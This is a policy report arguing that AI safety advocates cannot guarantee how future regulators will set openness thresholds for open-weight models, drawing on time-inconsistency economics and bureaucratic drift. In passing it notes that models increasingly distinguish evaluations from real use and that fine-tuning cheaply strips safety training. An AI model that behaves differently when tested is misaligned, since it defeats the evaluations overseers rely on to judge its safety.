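# Why today's AI safety advocates cannot bind future regulators' limits on open-weight models

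## What exactly is promised, and who doubts it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should limit the release of such models, since a model that helps a programmer or a hospital may also help someone break into a network or build a biological weapon. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, offer an assurance that the law should restrict only dangerous models and that developers may release all the others openly. This report calls that assurance the conditional promise. Some critics think the people who make it are lying. Others point out that, even if those people are sincere, the legislators, officials and judges who will later decide which models count as dangerous have made no such promise.

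### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Developers set them in training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and then choose how much access to give. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options, from letting users reach a model only through an app or a programming interface to letting anyone download the weights, sometimes with the training code and data. Most models that people call "open source" come without the code and data, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name for them.

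Researchers can study the inner workings of an open-weight model they could never afford to train. Small firms can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, and a user with sensitive records can run it without sending anything to an outside server.

Release is also final, with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. A company can monitor how people use a closed model, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or switch the model off, but it can do none of this once the weights are public. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again.

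Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can undo this with a short extra round of training, known as fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. Anyone who judges whether a model is safe to release therefore has to judge it without its safeguards, and has to get the answer right before release.

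### Where a law can draw the line

The conditional promise needs an openness threshold, a legal line above which the law restricts or burdens a model's release and below which it does not. Lawmakers can define this threshold in terms of computing power, money or the model's abilities.

The European Union's AI Act already contains a limited form of the conditional promise. It exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose "systemic risk", as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. To identify such models, the Act uses a compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that went into training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the extra duties that follow, including risk assessment and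 incident reporting.

A threshold based on a developer's revenue or research spending is easier to check and spares start-ups and universities, but a firm's accounts are poor evidence of what its model can do. A capability threshold fits the promise best, because "dangerous" refers to abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. But someone has to measure those abilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative capability threshold, covering any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art on broad benchmarks, and notes that regulators more often settle for compute, revenue or spending.

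A lower compute threshold is stricter because it covers more models. A threshold can also become stricter without changing, as models are trained with more compute. Training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace it grows tenfold in roughly twenty months, and a threshold that once covered only the largest models comes to cover mid-sized ones. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a regulator who wants to keep covering equally dangerous models has to lower the threshold.

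People who share a fear of catastrophe have drawn opposite policy conclusions from these trends. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, a threshold that is supposed to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism to pause AI development, recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly because efficiency gains soon make any fixed number obsolete. An advocate who promises only that the threshold will "keep up with the technology" could mean either approach.

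### Amodei's version of the promise

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models. He made the clearest recent version of the conditional promise in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, when US officials were weighing action against Chinese open-weight models and critics were accusing his company of wanting a ban. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them and provide value to businesses, developers and researchers.

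Amodei described two worries. One is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger that hardly depends on whether anyone publishes the weights. The other is misuse of capable models for cyber or biological attacks, where openness matters more because developers can neither monitor released weights nor withdraw them. Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would help with neither, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, before release. He wants to use these tests to determine whether openness adds risk. He also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less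 capable models entirely.

The post doesn't define "sufficiently capable", name anyone who may change the definition, or specify what should happen to an open-weight model that fails the test. The developer of a closed model can add filters and monitoring and try again. An open-weight developer has fewer remedies because users can remove any filters that come with the weights, so a test that formally treats both kinds of model the same may in practice end an open-weight release. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the AI safety movement, called the statement ambiguous for a related reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he pointed out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the industry is right, the best open-weight models could lose the statement's protection without Amodei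 breaking his word.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) had issued in June, supplies some of the detail missing from the post. Its obligations fall on developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small laboratory would therefore be exempt whatever it builds. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, so even the most detailed version of the promise would be open to reconsideration annually. Anthropic does not say whether the agency could rewrite the criteria, but it does ask for safeguards against overbroad discretion.

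### The doubters

Three days before Amodei's post, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, issued the first version of an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which had at first abstained, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has the same text, had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had not signed.

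The signatories accept much of Amodei's factual account. They agree that developers cannot control weights once released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that many outsiders find flaws one company misses, and that depending on a few closed providers creates a few points at which everything can fail. Amodei replied that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence takes years.

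The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". "Premature" is also a conditional word, and they do not say when a restriction would stop being premature or who should judge, just as Amodei does not say where danger begins. Nor do they discuss, as older critics did, what a later regulator might do with a power that an earlier one used sparingly.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. He argued that a licensing board with the final say over who may build such models would be potentially the most powerful group in the world. People who crave power would seek positions in the companies that hold the models and the government departments that make the decisions, so the founders' good intentions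 would not show how their successors would behave. Howard also thought the effects might be impossible to undo, much as the people he was criticising fear that a released model cannot be recalled. He was objecting to the licensing of development, which is more restrictive than the testing Amodei proposes. But he also held that an open model can never offer the safety guarantees of a closed one, because any user can retrain it, and that objection applies equally to a mandatory test.

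The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made the point about successors through fiction. In one story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, two researchers cannot get a harmless safety experiment approved by an agency that Congress set up to make AI safe. One reminds the other that a coalition with incompatible goals created the agency, that it follows procedures rather than pursuing the purpose he imagines, and that he would never assume an AI pursues a goal merely because its makers wanted it to. In another story, Congress requires a licence for models trained on too many FLOP, and every useful open-weight model disappears in 2025. That did not happen, and open-weight developers narrowed the gap with closed models that year. But 1a3orn offered the stories as patterns, and the one about the agency does not depend on a date or on anyone acting in bad faith.

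### How the promise could fail

Suppose an advocate says today that the law will never apply to models below the line, and ten years later it does. The advocate may have been insincere, may have later changed their mind, or may have meant it all along while other people made the decision.

The accusation that gets news coverage is that Anthropic is insincere. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others say that the company uses safety to defend its business, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies with closed models stand to gain when open ones come under scrutiny. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American companies from competition but says that this was never his goal. Later, in October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines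 its 'safety first' approach*, explains that under the bill the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Anthropic had little reason to make blocking a model so hard if it hoped the government would remove its open-weight rivals. Hashim still sees self-interest in the draft, because Anthropic wants protection from an executive branch that has already targeted it.

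In January 2024, 1a3orn disputed the claim that safety groups had never tried to restrict existing models, in an essay in Ben's Bites (2024). The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had proposed strict rules for any system trained with about 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, or scoring above 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. 1a3orn argued that the rules would have made it illegal to release Llama 2, which thousands of people were already building on. The group also wanted the threshold updated as algorithms improved, which 1a3orn read as "updated downwards".

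The thresholds that advocates propose have since risen. Another group, the Center for AI Policy, began with rules that would have covered Llama 2 and later mentioned 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic's June 2026 threshold is a hundred times higher than 10^23. The company has also loosened its own terms, having earlier suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million, a fifth of the present figure, in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. The frontier has moved too, so higher numbers don't necessarily mean that advocates have become more relaxed, but they do show that the terms change. Safety advocates attacked the October draft as too weak, and four days after the leak Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of it. Anthropic's rules for its own conduct, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),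 went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

Advocates also disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, whose thresholds for banning training outright range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

An advocate who is insincere or changes his mind still controls the outcome. This report is about the remaining case, in which the advocate is honest and doesn't change his mind, but has no say when regulators move the threshold. Amodei's motives don't affect this case, because a more trustworthy advocate would have no say either.

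### From advocate to enforcement

Advocates have the most control over a promise while it is being drafted, when the people writing the text can also set the threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, many of the specifics of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, came from its three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action.

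In the legislature, advocates have to share control over a bill's text. They can still persuade, trade and withdraw support at this stage, but they don't vote. LawAI recounts that the federal draft Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026 took the two of them months to negotiate. Obernolte wanted a bill that would override state AI laws and needed a Democrat to join him, and news of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, persuaded Trahan. By September, according to Gold's sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), the only bill with a chance before 2027 was a different one, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Similarly, in Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill with independent testing every six months, and weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without the testing.

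Advocates lose their special influence over a law once it is enacted. An agency then applies the threshold and may have power to change it, and advocates can send it comments like anyone else. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, objected to this power in SB 1047 in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He wrote that the new agency could "arbitrarily change" the compute threshold at which a fine-tuned model came under its oversight, and that interests hostile to open source would lobby it to do so. In Europe, the Commission can update the AI Act's FLOP threshold without full approval from Parliament.

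Courts come next, when a developer or the government sues. Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". A judge would have to decide what those words mean for a particular set of weights, though the people who chose them could file a brief. Under the company's October draft, the judge would not defer to the Commerce Department or to the outside evaluators.

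The last case is the emergency decision, which an official can take in a day under a law that wasn't written with open weights in mind. Amodei published an essay on AI policy on 11 June 2026. The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records. The administration later lifted the controls, and CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* cites a letter of 30 June from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Those were closed models under export controls, so no openness threshold changed. Still, Amodei, who made the clearest version of the conditional promise, could not decide who might use his own company's products that month, and he will have less say over what officials do with somebody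 else's weights.

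## Why might a regulator who agrees with the promise still break it?

Suppose the official who controls the threshold is someone the advocates would have picked themselves. She values open-weight models, wants to restrict only the dangerous ones, and meant it when she said so. She may still break the promise, because a policy that is best to announce can stop being best to carry out once other people have acted on the announcement. Economists worked out this problem, which they call time inconsistency, in the 1970s.

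### Patents, flood plains and inflation

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses patents as one example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will spend money on inventing. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only keeps the price up, so the efficient policy is to cancel it and let everyone copy. Inventors who expect this don't invent. The same logic can make a government too generous. Suppose it would prefer that nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and says it won't pay for levees there. If the houses are built anyway, protecting them is worth the cost. The builders know this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees.

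Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on what society wants and that officials know the effects of what they do. They call a policy consistent if officials choose the best action in each period, taking earlier private decisions as given and expecting later officials to choose in the same way. An official who sets policy this way in the second of two periods considers only its effects from then on. Someone planning both periods at the outset would also count how expecting that policy changed people's behaviour in the first period. The official therefore leaves out a term equal to how far the expected policy shifts early decisions, multiplied by how much those decisions matter to society. If either factor is zero, the official can safely do what looks best at each step. Otherwise, the total result will be worse than under a fixed plan, even though each choice was sensible. Kydland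 and Prescott therefore want officials to follow rules, and they add that the reason is not that officials are "stupid or evil".

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) models a central bank that wants exactly what the public wants. The bank can lower unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected. But people know it will face this temptation, so they expect the extra inflation in advance. As a result, unemployment stays where it was, and inflation is high anyway. The bank could announce zero inflation, but people wouldn't believe it, because they know that if they did, the bank would do better by breaking its promise.

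*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) defines a central bank's loss in each period as (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much a surprise helps. If expectations are already fixed, the bank does best by choosing inflation of b/a. With a and b both equal to 1, the bank's loss is −1/2 (a gain) if it cheats people who expected zero inflation, 0 if it has bound itself to zero inflation, and 1/2 if it is free to choose and people know it. Cheating would give the best result, but it can't work regularly on people who understand the bank's incentives, and the bank's freedom to try it leaves everyone with the worst of the three results.

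### The same problem with open weights

These numbers are invented for illustration. An open-weight ecosystem (the models and everything people build on them) yields benefits worth 10, of which 6 arrive before the regulator can restrict anything and 4 afterwards. It also brings an expected harm of 6, all in the later period. A restriction would prevent both this harm and the later benefits. Developers pay their costs at the start and recover them only if they can keep releasing models later.

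| What happens | Early benefit | Later benefit | Later harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator keeps the promise | 6 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| She breaks it and nobody saw it coming | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Developers foresee the breach and don't build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the regulator compares a net benefit of 4 from having the ecosystem with 0 from not having it, so she sincerely promises to leave it alone. By the later period, the early benefit of 6 has already arrived and no decision of hers can change it. Keeping the promise from then on brings 4 in benefits and 6 in harm, a net loss of 2, while restricting the ecosystem brings 0, so she restricts it.

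The only thing that has changed since the regulator made her promise is that she has already received the early benefits. Her preferences are the same, and she has learned nothing new, since she expected a harm of 6 when she promised. Developers can do the same arithmetic, and if they do, they never build. She then gets 0 instead of the 4 she would have gotten from a promise she couldn't break.

### How well does this fit?

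According to *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003), the problem arises when expectations about future policy shape private decisions today, and those decisions also affect other people. Open weights easily meet the second condition, because a developer who gives a model away gets only a small fraction of what others gain from it. Whether expected policy shapes developers' decisions depends on how much of their money is sunk, meaning that they can't get it back by changing course.

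The cost of training a finished model is sunk, but if rivals will overtake the model within a year, its developer has to earn a return quickly, and a restriction three years away hardly matters. Users may have more to lose. A hospital that has adapted an open model to its records, or a start-up whose product runs on one, has paid for software and skills that may not transfer to a closed service. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* describes American businesses' growing use of open models, including Chinese ones. Stokey points out that bad policy does more damage when capital is long-lived, and the long-lived capital here seems to belong mostly to people who build on open models.

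An AI company can still decide whether to do its next training run and whether to publish the results. It can use the same chips and engineers for a closed model as for an open one. Kydland and Prescott suspected that fear of future price controls was already keeping oil companies from developing new sources of oil. An oil company has few other uses for a well, but an AI company that fears a lower threshold can keep training models and sell access to them. The 0 in the table therefore means no open ecosystem, though there could still be plenty of AI.

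Nobody can recall released weights, so attackers keep their copies even if the regulator restricts a model that is already public. The later harm then doesn't fall to 0, and she gains little by breaking her word. A promise to leave published models alone is therefore fairly believable, even without a law to back it. She is tempted to break her word on the next release, because refusing it does prevent harm. So the example fits a series of models better than a single one.

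Doubt about the promise is also more likely to shrink the open ecosystem than to abolish it. Developers keep publishing open models although nobody knows what the rules will be. One of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, approached the performance of the leading American systems, and Axios credits its debut with setting off the industry's July letter. Some developers are outside the reach of American regulators, some expect to profit before any restriction arrives, and many presumably think a breach is possible but far from certain.

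Developers don't seem to rely on what safety advocates tell them. When they worried about restrictions in July 2026, they wrote to Washington. In Microsoft's version of the letter, they ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against the theft of value from closed models and oppose sweeping restrictions on the techniques involved. Others who worried about restrictions judged the government by its conduct. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought it reasonable to worry about a government ban or limit on open models, citing "what happened to Claude Fable 5", one of the two models covered by the Commerce Department's June order. A supporter of open models quoted in OODA Loop's *6 months to live for open models* had heard that the White House was discussing an executive order. He wrote that "this is how the dominoes start to fall",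 even though he expected the order to cover only Chinese models and government use.

If nobody relies on the advocates' promise, nobody loses money when it fails, but it can't achieve much either. Advocates who want companies to keep publishing harmless models, or to stop fighting mandatory tests, need those companies to believe the promise, and whether they do depends on what they see the regulator do.

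### A breach or an update?

A regulator who lowers the threshold may be keeping the promise. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei treated the risk of open models as a matter for testing. If tests show that smaller models than anyone expected can help build a biological weapon, the promise allows a regulator to lower the threshold to cover them.

The numerical example suggests a rough way to separate this from a breach. Keep the benefits as they were and vary the expected harm. If the harm is below 4, the regulator has no reason to restrict even in the later period. If it is above 10, the ecosystem was a bad bargain from the beginning and nobody who knew this would have promised to leave it alone, so restricting it on such evidence is a justified update. Between 4 and 10, the regulator gains by restricting although the original bargain would still be worth making. If she restricts here,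 she is breaking the promise. (The test is rough because a promise could state in advance that certain rare findings in this range will also trigger a restriction, and developers might build anyway.)

The word "dangerous" could mean a line at 4 or at 10. A regulator who restricts at a harm of 6 can honestly say that the ecosystem will do more harm than good from today on, and that this is what she means by "dangerous". A developer can answer that the harm was also 6 when she made the promise. An advocate who promises that only dangerous models will be restricted, without adding "compared with what we knew when we drew the line", leaves open whether regulators may restrict at any harm between 4 and 10.

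A threshold that follows the evidence might avoid the problem. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that scales up a risky technology while it and the regulator learn about the dangers, partly from the scaling and partly from the passage of time. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The best policy in their model is a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as she learns. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might know or want, this cap is the only one that never leaves her with a clearly better policy to switch to, so she can follow it without binding herself.

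Other policies can fail if a firm that knows the regulator isn't bound speeds up or stops early to influence the next rule. They can also fail if the regulator later rules out a possibility that had justified her original policy, or if she loses her reason to follow through once the technology has grown. This last case is closest to the example.

But advocates can't apply the result directly to open weights. The firm in this model makes no up-front investment that a later rule could wipe out, and with open weights that investment causes the problem. The cap also never falls, because Koh and Sanguanmoo treat scaling as irreversible. Bad news can stop a firm from scaling further but never makes it scale back. Lowering an openness threshold falls outside this setup, because it forbids or burdens the release of AI models that developers could have published freely the year before. The result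 supports a regulator who raises the threshold cautiously as evidence comes in, but we can infer much less from it about one who raises the threshold and then changes her mind.

### Why outsiders can't tell

Separating breaches from updates is useful only if people outside the agency can tell which has happened. *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) shows how this fails for a central bank, using a model adapted from Matthew Canzoneri's work, which first appeared in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1984). The bank has a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If demand is about to rise, the bank should supply more money, and doing so won't cause extra inflation. The public can see how much money the bank creates but not the forecast that is supposed to justify it.

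A bank that wants surprise inflation can therefore overstate its forecast by just enough to present the breach as a faithful response to the facts. When demand turns out lower than forecast, the bank can blame an honest error, and nobody can prove otherwise. Oh and Garfinkel conclude that the public can't judge the bank's reputation from its past actions. They find that a rule that ignores the private forecast would remove the bias towards inflation but would also stop the bank from responding when the forecast was right.

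An AI regulator is in a similar position. Suppose she privately estimates the harm at 7. Restricting at that level would be a breach, so she has a reason to report 12. Her estimate may rest on classified intelligence or on confidential tests of a company's model. She may also have a good reason not to publish the evidence, since a full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help others do the same. Outsiders are even less able to check her estimate than the public is to check a central bank's, because the public later learns what the demand for money was. If no attack follows a restriction, outsiders can't tell from this whether the restriction prevented one or the danger never existed.

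This hurts honest regulators too. Imagine 100 regulators, again with invented numbers. Half are faithful and lower the threshold only on real evidence of danger, which turns up for one in five of them. The other half are opportunists who lower it whenever they can. Ten faithful regulators and 50 opportunists will then lower the threshold, so a developer who sees it happen and can't inspect the evidence should put the odds at five to one that the regulator is an opportunist. He also knows beforehand that officials can get away with a breach because it will be hard to prove, so he has reason to doubt even a faithful regulator's promise.

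### Doesn't the regulator have a reputation to protect?

The best reply to this argument is that governments often resist such temptations. They usually don't cancel patents once the inventions exist, even though, by Kydland and Prescott's argument, they have a reason to. Stokey observes that countries with stable governments often honour their debts, protect intellectual property and keep taxes on capital moderate, even where officials are free to do otherwise. She explains this by reputation, since a government that will need investors again has a reason not to cheat them.

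Suppose the situation in the example repeats with each new generation of open-weight models, and developers remember what the regulator did. If she breaks the promise, she avoids a net loss of 2 in the current round, but developers don't build in the next round and she loses the 4 she would have had. If they forgive her after one round, she will keep the promise as long as she values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If they never forgive her, she will keep it as long as she values each round at least a third as much as the one before.

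Keeping a promise is harder for the central bank in Barro and Gordon's model. If the public distrusts the bank for only one period after a breach, the gain from breaking a zero-inflation rule exceeds the later loss unless the bank values the next period as much as the present. But the bank can keep a less ambitious promise. If it values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, it can credibly promise to hold inflation to about 5% of the level people would expect from an unconstrained bank. If it values the next period at half the present one, it can credibly promise a third of that level. Similarly, a regulator who could not credibly promise never to restrict models below the line might be able to make a weaker promise that people would believe.

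Reputation also requires that people can see a breach. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate with one that targets the growth of the money supply. In her model, the public sees the exchange rate directly but has to infer money growth from inflation, which also moves for other reasons. A bank that targets money growth will therefore sometimes lose its reputation even though it kept its word. For a bank that can't bind itself, the exchange rate can be the better choice even if it controls inflation less precisely.

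Lawmakers face much the same choice when they define an openness threshold. A compute threshold resembles the exchange rate, since anyone can read the number in the law and notice when a regulator changes it. A capability threshold fits the promise better, but outsiders can't easily check whether a regulator has applied it honestly, so it is easier to break unnoticed.

Even when everyone can see a breach, a regulator will keep her promise only if she cares enough about the future. In the example with one round of distrust, a regulator who values the next round at 0.4 of the present one faces a later loss worth 1.6, which is less than the 2 she gains by breaking her word. Barro and Gordon expect policymakers to care less about the future in wartime, and they list wars and recessions among the times when the benefit from cheating is greatest. They also note that reputation can't support the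 rule if everyone knows when the game will end. The policymaker will cheat in the last round because her reputation no longer matters. People foresee this, so she has no reason to keep her word in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end does less damage, but the more likely the game is to end, the less the future counts.

A new AI agency would also have to earn its reputation first. Stokey admits that theory explains little about how governments do this, and in models like hers permanent distrust is just as stable an outcome as trust. Developers so far have only a short record by which to judge the American government, and it includes the order of June 2026. The prospect of a bad reputation also gives an official little reason to keep the promise if she doesn't mind developers stopping their work, or if they will stop only after she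 has left office and her successor will bear the loss.

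## Who will control the threshold later, and what will they want?

The successor may also want something different. Suppose an open-weight ecosystem will yield 4 in later benefits and 3 in expected harm. The official who promised to leave it alone never has a reason to break her word, so she faces no problem of time inconsistency. She keeps her promise until she retires. Her successor, who made no such promise, accepts her estimates but gives harm from attacks twice the weight she did. He therefore counts 6 in harm against 4 in benefits and restricts the ecosystem.

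Turnover replaces the people who made a promise with people who didn't. Reputation and patience can lead a time-inconsistent official to keep her promise, but they do little to bind a successor who would be content to see developers stop building. Reputation restrains an official who wants them to continue. Patience makes the problem worse, because the more the successor cares about later years, the stronger his reason to restrict.

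Shepsle (1999) points out in *The political economy of state reform* that promises between politicians aren't legally binding. Other people therefore take seriously only the promises that a politician will later find worthwhile to keep. An AI safety advocate can't make such a promise about a future regulator's limits on open-weight models, because the regulator will decide whether to keep it.

### What turnover costs someone who builds

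A company can spend 40 now on products that run on open-weight models (the numbers are illustrative). It gets 100 back if the threshold is still in place when the returns are due, and nothing if it isn't. At each new term of office, the threshold has a 0.8 probability of staying in place.

| Terms until the project pays off | Chance that the threshold survives | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80 |
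| 2 | 0.64 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 41 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 33 |

In this example, each government has an 80% chance of keeping the threshold, so a company that asked any one of them about its plans would probably get an honest and reassuring answer. Yet the investment is worth making only if it has to survive no more than four terms. If each government had a 90% chance of keeping the threshold, that limit would rise to eight terms.

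In the table, each term's outcome is independent of the others, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the parties have settled the question, in which case every government keeps the threshold, and an even chance that they haven't, in which case each keeps it with a probability of 0.6. The chance of surviving the first term is still 0.8, but the expected return after five terms is 54 instead of 33. So a company with a long-lived project should care more about whether the losers of the next election also accept the threshold than about who wins.

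### An agency with aims of its own

A threshold can move without an election, because the officials who apply a law may not want what the legislature wanted. Political scientists call the resulting gap bureaucratic drift. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed it in two articles, published in 1987 and 1989. *The Political Economy of Law*, which they wrote under the joint name McNollgast, gives three conditions that together produce it: the agency can act before legislators have given their informed consent, it wants something different from them, and they can't reverse its decision without difficulty.

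An agency in charge of an openness threshold could easily meet all three conditions. It would have the test results before anyone in Congress did. Its staff might expect to be blamed if a model they had allowed was used in an attack, but not if a useful model went unreleased. An agency that had grown close to the developers would instead raise the threshold. The House, the Senate and usually the president would have to agree to overrule the agency by statute. McNollgast conclude that an agency is safe as long as it keeps one of them satisfied enough to block such a statute.

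Legislators can't check everything an agency does, but they can give affected groups the right to take part in its decisions and wait for them to complain. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire alarm" oversight. In McNollgast's model, a group that likes the original policy can get it restored by complaining, but complaining takes resources. The agency can therefore move the policy until the change would hurt the group more than complaining would.

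Suppose that contesting a rule costs an association of open-weight developers 5, and each halving of the threshold costs its members 2 (these numbers are also invented). The agency can halve the threshold twice, from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, without provoking a complaint. A third halving would bring the members' loss to 6, so the association would contest the rule. If the agency judges this correctly, it will stop at two and there will be no dispute. University groups with no money for lawyers would have to put up with larger losses. Legislators may not mind much, since McNollgast note that groups too scattered to take part in a proceeding seldom have much influence on elections.

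The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 supports this kind of oversight. An agency has to announce a proposed rule, take comments, answer the evidence and keep a record. If it skips a step, anyone harmed as a result can sue. Developers would hear about a lower threshold before it took effect, and Congress would have time to object.

Critics doubt that such procedures bind anyone for long, because the "enacting coalition", the people who wrote them, leave office and their successors decide how to use them. In *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, Shapiro says he had found support for this view in state regulation of child care centres, but the first Trump administration made him reconsider. Courts repeatedly blocked its policies because it hadn't followed the required steps. The Supreme Court, for example, stopped it from adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the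 Census Bureau hadn't given a reasoned explanation. Legislators long out of office had therefore constrained a hostile administration. Shapiro adds that the administration might have achieved many of its aims if it had enlisted the civil servants who know the procedures instead of fighting them. A regulator with competent staff who wants a lower threshold can expect the procedures to delay her, but they don't specify where the threshold should be.

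### The next majority

A complaint restores the original threshold only if the people who receive it still want that threshold. McNollgast's fire-alarm model assumes that the legislature's aim stays the same. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) treats an agency's structure as a deal that legislators and the president make in advance to stop one another from later pulling the agency away from it. In a commentary published with that article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle considered people who were never party to the deal. A later legislature may want something else, and political scientists call this departure from the original aim coalitional drift.

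Horn and Shepsle saw a trade-off between preventing drift by the agency and preventing drift by later legislatures. Legislators can keep an agency obedient by controlling its budget, summoning its head to hearings and making its rules easy to block. But when they lose their seats, the next majority inherits these powers and may get the threshold moved without passing a law. If the legislators instead give the agency secure funding and a head who is hard to dismiss, both they and the next majority will find it hard to steer, and the agency's own opinion of open-weight models will count for more.

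Jonathan Macey, a law professor, answered in 1992 that a well-designed agency can reduce both kinds of drift at once. He also doubted that slow procedures protect the original bargain. Delay gives legislators time to stop an agency that strays from the bargain, but it also gives later interest groups and Congresses time to add their own preferences to the policy.

Lawmakers may be most careless about who will control the threshold later when their own party holds both Congress and the presidency. They worry less about bureaucratic drift under a friendly president and can leave more to the agencies. But MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, point out that every unified government ends, and that the next coalition can then use the same broad powers. They study statutory deadlines as a way to limit both risks, since a deadline can push an agency to write its rules while the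 lawmakers who wanted them are still in charge. A deadline for an openness threshold would at least let the lawmakers who required it see the first number, but it wouldn't stop a later agency from revisiting it.

Career officials might offer some protection, as a parable from Shepsle suggests. An old farmer is tempted to eat the goose that lays golden eggs because he won't live to collect many more. If custom requires his eldest son to help kill it, the goose is safer, since the son expects to inherit it. Likewise, an agency head about to leave might want credit for a dramatic restriction but need help from deputies who hope to run the agency later. The son protects the goose because he wants the eggs, though. A deputy who sees open-weight models mainly as a hazard has no such reason to refuse, and may have long wanted the restriction.

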